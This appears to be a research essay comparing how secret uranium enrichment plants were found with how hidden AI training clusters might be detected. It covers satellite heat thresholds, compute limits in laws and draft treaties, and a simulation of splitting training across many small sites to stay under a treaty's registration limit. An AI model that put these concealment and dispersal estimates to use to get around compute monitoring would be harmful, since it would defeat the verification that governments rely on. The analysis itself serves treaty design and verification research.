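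The analysts also measured the building. They thought it was large enough to make reactor fuel but that making weapon-grade uranium would need at least twice the floor area. They concluded that Lanzhou could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and would more likely do so in 1968 or 1969. High enrichment takes thousands of stages, so a small building seemed to limit how far the plant could enrich uranium.

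In *The Chinese Test*, a memorandum he wrote as the State Department's director of intelligence, Hughes says that the plant looked complete and ready to operate by September 1963, when analysts had a new photograph of it. They still judged that it was not operating. They had meanwhile found a small reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, and expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from there.

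The American misjudgement lasted until the test. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes the last months. Satellite photographs revealed a test site at Lop Nur in the summer of 1964. In an estimate of 26 August, American analysts acknowledged that it would be odd to prepare a site with nothing to test, but still concluded that a test would probably come after the end of the year. In September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test a bomb at almost any time. CIA analysts thought that, on balance, their own evidence was against this. China exploded a bomb on 16 October, and data collected by the US Air Force showed that it contained enriched uranium.

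Two weeks later, Hughes went through the possible sources of the uranium. The Soviets might have supplied it, but China had publicly accused them of refusing to provide even a sample bomb. A second diffusion plant would have needed about 100 megawatts, which was hard to reconcile with what the Americans knew of the Chinese grid. An electromagnetic plant, like the wartime one at Y-12, would have been inefficient but could have escaped notice. A later estimate in the State Department records was that Lanzhou had enriched the uranium part of the way and an electromagnetic plant had done the rest.

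Burr confirms that the uranium came from Lanzhou. The analysts had assumed it had to reach weapon grade in one continuous pass through the cascade. Another reassessment, published by the National Security Archive, pointed out that the operators could have worked in batches, collecting partly enriched gas and running it through the same stages again. This is slow, but the reassessment estimated that it could yield at least 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year without more floor space.

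American intelligence had photographed China's Lanzhou plant five years before the country's first nuclear test and correctly identified its process as gaseous diffusion. Analysts were wrong about the equipment inside the building and how the operators would use it, which aerial photographs could not show. The argument based on electricity was more accurate, since China had no second diffusion plant producing bomb material at the time.

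### A diffusion plant nobody saw

On 18 November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the retired admiral who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, announced that his country had enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. The pilot plant was at Pilcaniyeu, near Bariloche, about 1,000 miles south-west of Buenos Aires. According to the CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983), there had been no earlier sign that Argentina was seriously considering a diffusion plant. The Washington Post (1983) reported that American intelligence agencies had been "caught by surprise". The announcement apparently also surprised Argentina's president-elect, Raúl Alfonsín.

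Castro Madero presented the work as a response to the United States' decision in 1978 to stop supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors. The CIA had no independent proof that the plant worked, but thought the claim was probably true. Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, visited on 24 November and confirmed that a pilot plant existed. The CIA did not know how Argentina had acquired the technology, but Castro Madero's remarks suggested that Argentina had imported at least some of the components, so there may have been a trail of purchases that nobody had followed.

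Argentina planned to make about 500 kilograms of uranium a year at 20 percent enrichment, which takes roughly 21,000 SWU. At the American rate of 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the full-size plant would have drawn about 6 megawatts on average, and the pilot module presumably drew much less. Even the full-size plant's load would have been less than a hundredth of the one Reeves traced to Verkh Neyvinsk, and an analyst reading a map of the national grid would have had no reason to notice it.

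The project moved slowly. In a 1985 assessment held by the Wilson Center, the CIA did not expect the plant to be fully operational until 1987 or 1988. World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* gives the plant's first period of operation as 1983 to 1989.

### How warm a roof has to be

The Lanzhou analysts had argued over whether a building they could see was running. Heat is a more direct sign of operation than transformers, and Hui Zhang and Frank von Hippel worked out how large a plant has to be before a satellite can measure its heat. Their aim in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (2000) was to check that countries which had promised to stop making bomb material had shut down their old plants, rather than to find secret ones.

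Cooling towers or a river carry away most of a diffusion plant's heat, but the process areas stay so warm that workers ventilate them through the roof. Satellites can measure that warmth in the thermal infrared, the long wavelengths at which objects near room temperature glow. Heat sensors have coarse pixels, however, and a pixel records the average temperature of everything inside it. A small warm building shows up only if

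A × (T − T₀) ≥ Aₚ × ΔT

where A is the warm area, T its temperature, T₀ the temperature of its surroundings, Aₚ the ground area of one pixel and ΔT the smallest difference the sensor can detect. The rule applies to any warm roof, a data centre's included. For Landsat-5, which has a 120-metre thermal pixel and a sensitivity of 0.5 to 1 °C, the right-hand side is 7,000 to 14,000 square metre-degrees. For Landsat-7 it is 2,000 to 4,000, and for ASTER, a more sensitive instrument launched in 1999, about 1,600.

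The Portsmouth plant in Ohio passes this test easily. Each of its three process buildings covers several Landsat-5 pixels, and in normal operation the plant used about 2.6 kilowatts per square metre of building. The sensors could detect an increase of 1 to 6 watts per square metre, roughly a thousandth as much. The physicist Adam Bernstein studied a Landsat-5 image from March 1994 in which the roofs are plainly warmer than the ground around them. The roofs are fainter in an image from February 1991, probably because of a stiff wind, but steam from the cooling towers shows that the plant was running.

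Lanzhou was a borderline case. It used almost as much power per square metre, about 2.4 kilowatts at its final size, but its building is only 60 metres wide, too narrow to fill a Landsat-5 pixel, which raises the detection threshold two to four times. A Landsat-5 heat image from February 1989 shows no trace of the building. Zhang and von Hippel could not tell whether the plant was idle or below the threshold, although they expected Landsat-7 and ASTER to do better. An ordinary photograph with one-metre resolution, taken in February 2000, showed no vapour rising from the cooling towers, so they concluded that the plant was not operating.

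They also tested whether Landsat-5 could detect heat from Kahuta, Pakistan's centrifuge plant, and it fell far short. They estimated the plant's process buildings at 650 to 1,100 square metres, less than a tenth of one Landsat-5 pixel. By their formula, the roof would have to be 6 to 22 °C warmer than its surroundings to be detected. Yet a centrifuge plant gives off only 150 to 460 watts per square metre, compared with about 70 for an American office building. A Landsat-5 image from 1992 showed no convincing heat even from a commercial Dutch centrifuge plant roughly the size of a whole pixel.

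Operators could also hide some of the heat by releasing warm water through a long perforated pipe on the bed of a large river. They could mix dry air into a cooling tower to suppress its plume, but the tower would lose much of its cooling capacity. Zhang and von Hippel's companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, limits its main finding to cases without significant concealment.

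Commercial satellite cameras have improved greatly since 2000. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) says that several companies can now resolve 25 centimetres and that others can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres. In 2021 Korda and other researchers found 320 new Chinese missile silos, largely because the builders had covered them with distinctive inflatable domes. A centrifuge plant has no such cover, and a sharper image of its ordinary roof would not identify it.

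### The electricity needed for one bomb a year

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which a country could make a bomb. Producing 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Portsmouth drew 2,260 megawatts when it ran at its full capacity of 8.3 million SWU a year, or about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU. A diffusion plant of that efficiency making one bomb's worth a year would need

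5,000 SWU × 2,400 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1,400 kW

A modern centrifuge plant needs roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, which gives

5,000 SWU × 50 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 30 kW

or about the draw of a dozen electric kettles. Zhang and von Hippel used a range of 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours, more typical of older plants, and at those rates the centrifuge plant would need 60 to 170 kilowatts. Any of these loads would be lost in the demand of a small factory. Even the diffusion figure, 1.4 megawatts, is less than one percent of what K-25 was designed to use.

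On these numbers, a country could have hidden a small diffusion plant long before it had centrifuges. Hardly anyone tried, because the number of stages depends on the enrichment and hardly at all on the output. A plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year in a single cascade would need some 4,000 stages, more than K-25 had, with tiny, airtight barriers, pumps and valves. Small pumps waste a larger share of their power, and every stage needs maintenance however little gas passes through it, so the cost of each SWU falls steeply as the plant grows. The owners of diffusion plants also wanted enough uranium for whole arsenals, and later for power stations, and at full capacity Portsmouth could do the work of about 1,600 one-bomb plants.

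Centrifuges remove this pressure to build big. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a tall rotor, and the heavier molecules gather towards the wall. Each machine separates the isotopes so much better than a barrier does that a few dozen stages can reach weapon grade. Builders can increase output by adding machines side by side. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the early machines of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, did 1 SWU a year or less, and its best models by 2004 were approaching 100. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would have taken at least 5,000 of the early machines but little more than 50 of the best.

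Centrifuges also hold very little gas, so operators can start and stop them quickly. A diffusion plant making weapon-grade uranium takes two or three months to reach steady production, so a satellite that passes every few days will detect it running. Zhang and von Hippel warned that a small centrifuge plant could start and stop between passes.

### Iraq, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea

In the 1980s Iraq took a different route to smaller equipment, electromagnetic separation, which the United States had abandoned for large-scale enrichment after the war and most Western specialists considered obsolete. It built its main plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a second at Ash Sharqat. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout this period. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, but in practice the inspectors checked only the sites and material that Iraq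 had declared. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes the programme as largely missed until 1991.

American aircraft bombed Tarmiya during the 1991 Gulf War, but their commanders did not know its purpose. After the war an Iraqi defector described the programme. In June inspectors photographed trucks hauling away the magnets from the separators while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Laboratories analysed dust that inspectors had wiped from Iraqi equipment, and the results helped to disprove the cover stories. Hughes's 1964 memorandum had already listed an electromagnetic plant as the kind that could go undetected in China.

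Purchases of foreign parts exposed Pakistan's enrichment plant. According to the CIA memorandum on Argentina, Pakistan illegally obtained centrifuge technology from Urenco in the mid-1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, took the designs home and began building at Kahuta in 1976. Pakistani industry could not yet make everything the machines needed, so his agents bought parts in Europe. In 1978 they ordered inverters, which supply the high-frequency current for centrifuge motors, from a British firm. A member of Parliament asked questions about the sale, and by the spring of 1979 the press had reported the story and the United States had cut off aid. The plant still began operating in the mid-1980s, according to Zhang and von Hippel.

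Iran bought designs and parts from Khan's network. It started work at Natanz around 2000 and put the main enrichment halls underground. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group named the site at a press conference in Washington. American agencies may already have known about it, since they had been following Iran's purchases. Satellite photographs published that winter showed the buried halls under construction, but by then analysts knew where to look. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003.

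Iran hid its next plant more carefully, in tunnels under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building an enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site for some years. Iran had probably learned before its declaration that they knew about the plant. The hall had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough for a bomb programme.

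North Korea's plant stood in the middle of the Yongbyon nuclear complex, which outsiders had photographed for decades. As of July 2008, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, inspectors had reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged. In November 2010, officials at Yongbyon showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall they said held 2,000 working centrifuges. The hall was in a building that had once made reactor fuel. The officials told him that work had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the inspectors.

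The North Koreans gave the capacity as 8,000 SWU a year, which would require between 50 and 270 kilowatts. Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. Nineteen months also seemed too short to learn the technology from nothing, and specialists concluded that North Korea had probably tested its centrifuges at another site that it had not shown to visitors.

The table summarizes these cases. Most of the starting dates are approximate. The discovery dates are when the public learned of each plant, though governments may have known earlier, except for the two Cold War sites that are dated by when intelligence agencies found them.

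| Site | Process | What revealed it | Years from start of construction to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk, Soviet Union | Gaseous diffusion | Intelligence reports, before 1958 | Less than 12 |
| Lanzhou, China | Gaseous diffusion | Aerial photographs, 1959; the bomb test of 1964 revealed its weapon-grade output | About 1, and 6 to the test |
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | Gaseous diffusion | The owner's announcement, 1983 | Up to 5 |
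| Tarmiya, Iraq | Electromagnetic | A defector and postwar inspections, 1991 | About 4 |
| Kahuta, Pakistan | Centrifuge | Purchases in Europe, 1978–79 | 2 to 3 |
| Natanz, Iran | Centrifuge | An opposition group, 2002 | About 2 |
| Fordow, Iran | Centrifuge | Western intelligence, made public in 2009 | 2 to 3 |
| Yongbyon, North Korea | Centrifuge | The owner's invitation to a visitor, 2010 | About 1.5 |

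Nobody found any of the centrifuge plants by measuring heat or electricity. Purchases or people exposed Kahuta, Natanz and Tarmiya. The short interval at Yongbyon is weak evidence of anyone's skill at detection, because North Korea chose when to reveal the plant, as Argentina did with Pilcaniyeu.

### Kemp's argument

Many specialists long assumed that a country could not easily hide an enrichment plant. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004) called this the received wisdom and published a report to qualify it. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went much further in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), arguing that neither detection nor export controls can be relied on to stop a country that wants centrifuges.

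Kemp's first claim is that nearly every country can now make a basic centrifuge, a design from the 1960s, without foreign help or controlled materials. He based this on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on declassified American and British government studies. A summary by the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins says 13 of the 20 countries succeeded on their own, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives the number as 14. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges.

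The second claim is that a small plant gives outsiders almost nothing to detect. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his description of a plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it for perhaps 20 million dollars, and it would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. The 30-kilowatt figure is consistent with this description, and a plant with its own generator would not show up as a load on the grid.

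Centrifuge motors also emit radio waves. Habib's *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (2007) calculated these emissions for 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani type. Each does about 5 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them make about one bomb's worth of enriched uranium a year. A receiver should pick up the radio waves at a distance of 0.5 to 3 kilometres if the building is unshielded. That would help an inspector who already suspected a particular district, but searching a country the size of Iran would take a huge number of receivers.

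Chemical traces are also scarce. The gas in a centrifuge plant is below atmospheric pressure, as it was at K-25, so a leak draws air in and lets very little uranium out. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, therefore suggested looking instead for the plants that make the uranium hexafluoride. Any gas that escapes there reacts with moisture to form uranyl fluoride, a dust found only around uranium processing. In MIT News' *Explained*, he imagines sampling the air for this dust with cheap solar-powered boxes spread across a country, and using weather records to trace a detection back to a few buildings. No such sensor was ready, and *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* attributes the lack of any robust system to cost, detector limits and simple countermeasures.

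Kemp concludes that governments should put less faith in controlling technology and more effort into addressing the reasons countries want bombs, such as security threats and the status the weapons bring.

### Replies to Kemp

Some of the best replies come from Kemp himself, who does not want to abolish export controls. Jenkins reports that he accepts that they slow countries down by forcing them to develop the technology at home, and that they can keep a country from building the most efficient machines. He also says a government has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network but gave up its programme after American and British pressure. Much of the equipment went to the United States, where President George W. Bush inspected some of it at Oak Ridge.

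His history of 20 countries is better evidence that countries can build centrifuges alone than that they can do it secretly. Several that did so, such as Italy and Sweden, never made bombs and were not hiding the work from a hostile intelligence service. In the cases above, governments that tried to hide bomb programmes usually relied on foreign suppliers, as Pakistan, Iran and Libya did, and Pakistan's suppliers exposed its programme. A country that made everything itself would not leave a trail of foreign purchases, but it would need more engineers and workshops at home, and any of those workers could reveal the programme.

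Trade records may also reveal more than they used to. *Signals in the Noise*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American foundation, describes a two-year trial with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies. Their software searched more than four million public trade records and produced 50 new leads. The US government put at least ten of the companies and other entities identified by the project on an export control list. The trial could not show how much the software missed, so it does not support NTI's suggestion that evading detection may one day be impossible.

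Allison and Herzog think that detection still has the advantage over concealment, and credit the IAEA and national intelligence agencies with keeping the odds of undetected bomb programmes low for much of the period after the Cold War. They expect the advantage to shift toward concealment if artificial intelligence supplies expertise that now requires specialists, while inspection agencies improve only in bursts after a crisis. Their model gives detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, but these numbers are assumptions chosen to represent the current consensus, so they aren't evidence for it.

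Kemp and his critics disagree about how often spies, suppliers and defectors will expose a secret enrichment plant, and the historical record is a poor guide to that. Kemp told MIT News that the best information about Iran's programme came from traditional intelligence, and he expects a secret programme to need enough people to give spies some chance of finding it. His critics do not claim that satellites can pick out a centrifuge hall.

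### The plants that are not in the table

The table includes only plants that were found. If outsiders discovered half of all secret enrichment plants within about four years and never discovered the rest, the table would look just as it does now, and averaging its last column would suggest that secrecy seldom lasts long. For example, outsiders inferred North Korea's probable earlier test site only because North Korea displayed a later plant.

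A bomb test eventually exposes some successful secret enrichment, as it did in China. But Kemp notes that most countries able to make nuclear weapons have stopped short of building them. A government that enriched a little uranium and stored it without testing a device would not be exposed this way.

Analysts also find plants mainly where they are already looking. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* explains that high-resolution images concentrate on high-priority places, that secret work is likely to happen elsewhere, and that an analyst may hesitate to pay for images of a place that turns out to be empty. Searching more widely also turns up more innocent sites that look suspicious, like the shale works near Hechingen that caused a wartime scare. Iran, Iraq and North Korea were under scrutiny for years before anyone exposed the plants described here. Argentina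 drew less attention, and its plant stayed secret until Castro Madero announced it.

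## How small or scattered could a frontier training cluster be?

AI chips, like centrifuges, work in parallel, so an owner can add computing by adding chips. The largest clusters already use more electricity and cost more than K-25 did, but an owner with a reason to hide could build a much smaller cluster and take longer to train a model.

### K-25 beside two AI sites

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of large AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expresses their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. It usually gives their power as IT power, the electricity the computers use, excluding cooling and other overhead.

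According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile updated in September 2026, Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 237 megawatts of IT power. K-25's own power station had a capacity of 238 megawatts. The site at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, has 824 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. With cooling, the site's total power exceeds a gigawatt.

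| | K-25 | Google Omaha | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 193 MW design load | 237 MW IT power | 824 MW IT power |
| Computing capacity | none | 199,000 H100-equivalents | 1,019,000 H100-equivalents |
| Floor area | 5.26 million sq ft | no estimate | about 4 million sq ft |
| Cost in current dollars | $6.8 billion | $9.0 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Peak workforce | 25,266 | no estimate | more than 6,400 |
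| Start to first output | 21 months | 28 months | 16 months |
| Start to newest section | 30 months, with K-27 | 55 months | 29 months |

Abilene's floor area and peak workforce come from gentic.news' *Stargate Abilene* and are less certain than the other figures. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Construction can be much faster than at either AI site in the table. In Memphis, xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

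K-25 cost about 35 million of today's dollars per megawatt of design load, and both AI sites cost about 38 million per megawatt of IT power. The similarity is a coincidence. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), servers and other IT hardware account for 30 billion of the typical 44 billion dollars per gigawatt. So about two-thirds of the cost is for equipment that trucks could move elsewhere, whereas K-25's barriers and pumps were useful only in a complete cascade.

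Epoch AI calls the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project somewhat inapt, because a project as large as today's AI sites is much harder to keep secret. But the Army hid K-25's purpose from Oak Ridge's neighbours, not its size. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that nobody could have built K-25 at a twentieth of the size and run it for longer, as a developer might with a training cluster.

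### How few chips would be enough

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and developers measure a training run by its total FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 35 percent of that speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

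With 10,000 chips it takes ten times as long, about 331 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) converts chips to megawatts at about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s. The table's last column adds 30 percent for cooling and other overhead, which is typical of the sites Epoch AI tracks.

| H100 chips | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | IT power | Power with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
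| 1,000,000 | 3 | 17 | 1,000 MW | 1,300 MW |
| 100,000 | 33 | 165 | 100 MW | 130 MW |
| 10,000 | 331 | 1,653 | 10 MW | 13 MW |

A 10²⁶ FLOP run uses about 79 million kilowatt-hours before overhead on any of the three clusters, but a smaller cluster spreads that energy over more time. If a developer could train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format in which the H100 is about twice as fast, the run would take roughly half as many days.

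Developers rarely publish the training compute of their newest models. As of July 2026, Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and informal guesses put the largest models of 2026 at around 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about 430 days, but a cluster as large as Abilene could finish it in about six weeks.

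A developer in a race has little reason to spend a year on a small cluster, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Epoch AI models the longest sensible run as a question of opportunity cost. In Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the limit is

T = 1 ÷ (h + s + i)

where h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of hardware value, training methods and spending, as natural logarithms. Robi Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. At present hardware gives 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year, training methods become 3 times as efficient, and spending on frontier models grows 3.5-fold. The logarithms add up to 2.67, so T is about four and a half months.

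Rahman then assumes that a strict treaty has cut the three growth rates to 6, 50 and 3 percent, which raises T to about 740 days. Finishing 10²⁶ FLOP within today's limit takes about 24,000 H100s and 24 megawatts. Under the treaty, it would take about 4,500 H100s and 4.5 megawatts. At Rahman's prices, which come to about $50,000 per installed H100, the smaller cluster would cost about $225 million, roughly a thirtieth of K-25's cost. A treaty that slowed everyone down would therefore also make smaller hidden clusters worth running.

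Rahman points out that a long training run gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it. A shorter run needs more chips, which requires more money and means more people know about it.

### Better chips and better methods

Google's Omaha buildings each have about 79 megawatts of IT power. The first, finished in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, finished in 2026, holds 111,000, and Epoch AI expects the fifth to hold 401,000 in 2028. That would be a tenfold gain in computing capacity for the same power in a little over four years, or about 1.7-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, a second Texas site for OpenAI should reach 3.6 million H100-equivalents on 1,400 megawatts, or less than 0.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

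Better methods reduce the amount of arithmetic needed for training. If they make training three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Newer chips would cut the energy used per FLOP to about a third over the same period. Together these trends would reduce the power needed for the year-long run in the table from 10 megawatts to about 0.4 megawatts.

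The recent rate of progress may be higher, but the evidence is disputed. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Their calculation covered 13 models, all from one company.

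gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, writes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the jump is probably a one-off. gw believes OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused computing power at once. Better methods would help the owner of a hidden cluster, but gains that came from using more chips would not make a small cluster more capable.

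### Where laws and proposed treaties draw the line

What counts as "frontier" changes over time, so laws and draft treaties use fixed compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies transparency and incident-reporting rules to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

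Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development internationally. Four of them set compute thresholds. Ananthi Al Ramiah, Aaron Scher and Andrea Miotti each led a group that wrote one, and Anthony Aguirre wrote the fourth. Their comparison table converts the proposals' limits on computing speed to the equivalent number of H100s.

| Proposal | Bans runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Limits on computing speed |
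|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for 331 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 45 H100s for two years and draw about 45 kilowatts, slightly more than a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. The stricter treaty would cover models well below today's frontier, partly to allow for better training methods, so its inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters.

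Some AI companies are now discussing limits based on loss instead of FLOP. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits and hold back from each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, a rival developer, and published the company's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. An outside monitor could also look for the chips and electricity a large run needs, but only someone who can test the model can measure its loss.

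### Splitting a run between large sites

An owner who needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips can spread them across several sites. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which lists an adjustment for each parameter. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and make the same adjustments before they start the next batch.

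The sites therefore have to exchange messages as long as the model repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical run with 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the chips take about 4.8 seconds to process each batch. To add no more than 5 percent to the training time, the sites must exchange gradients in a quarter of a second. This requires a link of 6 petabits a second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Distance is less of a problem, since a signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds.

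The network would cost about $410 million, less than one percent of the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has tested the idea on a smaller scale by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because a network adds points of failure and needs permits in many places.

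Splitting a run among the 23 sites would do little to hide it, because even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, more than K-25's power station could supply. But the design is for a run about a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. A 100-megawatt cluster divided equally among ten sites would need only 10 megawatts at each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that groups of about 5,000 chips might combine for a large run, so inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

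### Training over ordinary internet connections

A developer could go further and use small groups of chips linked only by the public internet. The time to exchange one gradient is roughly

t = 2 × N × b ÷ B

where N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits used for each, and B the connection's speed in bits per second. The factor of two covers sending and receiving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over a consumer connection of 60 megabits a second. One exchange takes about eight days. The run needs some 235,000 of them, so it would last about 5,000 years.

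Researchers have several ways to reduce the bandwidth needed between sites. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies exchange updates. Quality fell only slightly with as many as 500 steps between exchanges. Other methods shorten the messages by storing each number in fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. A third approach lets the chips keep computing while the previous exchange is still in progress. One combination of these methods needed only a hundredth of the bandwidth.

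Some groups divide the model so that no site has to hold all of it. Others have spread reinforcement learning across sites. In this later stage of training, a model improves by attempting problems and receiving scores. It is easier to distribute because most of the work is generating attempts, which machines can do separately. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way.

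The price is lower efficiency. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 sites would need

1.5^(ln 10,000 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 6

times as much computing as one big cluster to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI presents this as a naive extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model across anything like that many sites.

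When Epoch AI surveyed the field in December 2025, the largest decentralized training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in roughly five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and expects the networks to grow between 30- and 3,000-fold, based on the size that volunteer computing projects and Bitcoin mining have reached.

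That forecast is about companies and volunteers who have to attract other people's spare chips, so it applies less to a government that already owns the chips and wants to scatter them. The government's main technical constraints would be bandwidth and lost efficiency, but Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit dispersed training soon.

Dispersed training has legitimate uses too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) mentions training on private data that its owners will not share, and preventing a few companies from controlling all the computing power. So an inspector who found a small group of chips exchanging gradients with others could not assume that the owner was trying to avoid detection.

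### MIRI's simulation

Scher's group at MIRI drafted a treaty that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips in different places would count as a cluster if they worked together over a network, so the treaty would prohibit secret training across many small sites. This would be hard to enforce, because an owner caught with one small group of chips could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

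Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much a well-funded developer could do under this rule. In the simulation, each site has at most the equivalent of 16 H100s and a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, and runs can last up to 740 days. The authorities monitor traffic, power, water and satellite images, and inspect suspected sites. The simulator extrapolates efficiency losses from published experiments to larger runs.

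| Limit | Cost of hardware to reach it | Share of computing left after dispersal losses | Single-site run that would give an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's draft treaty) | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

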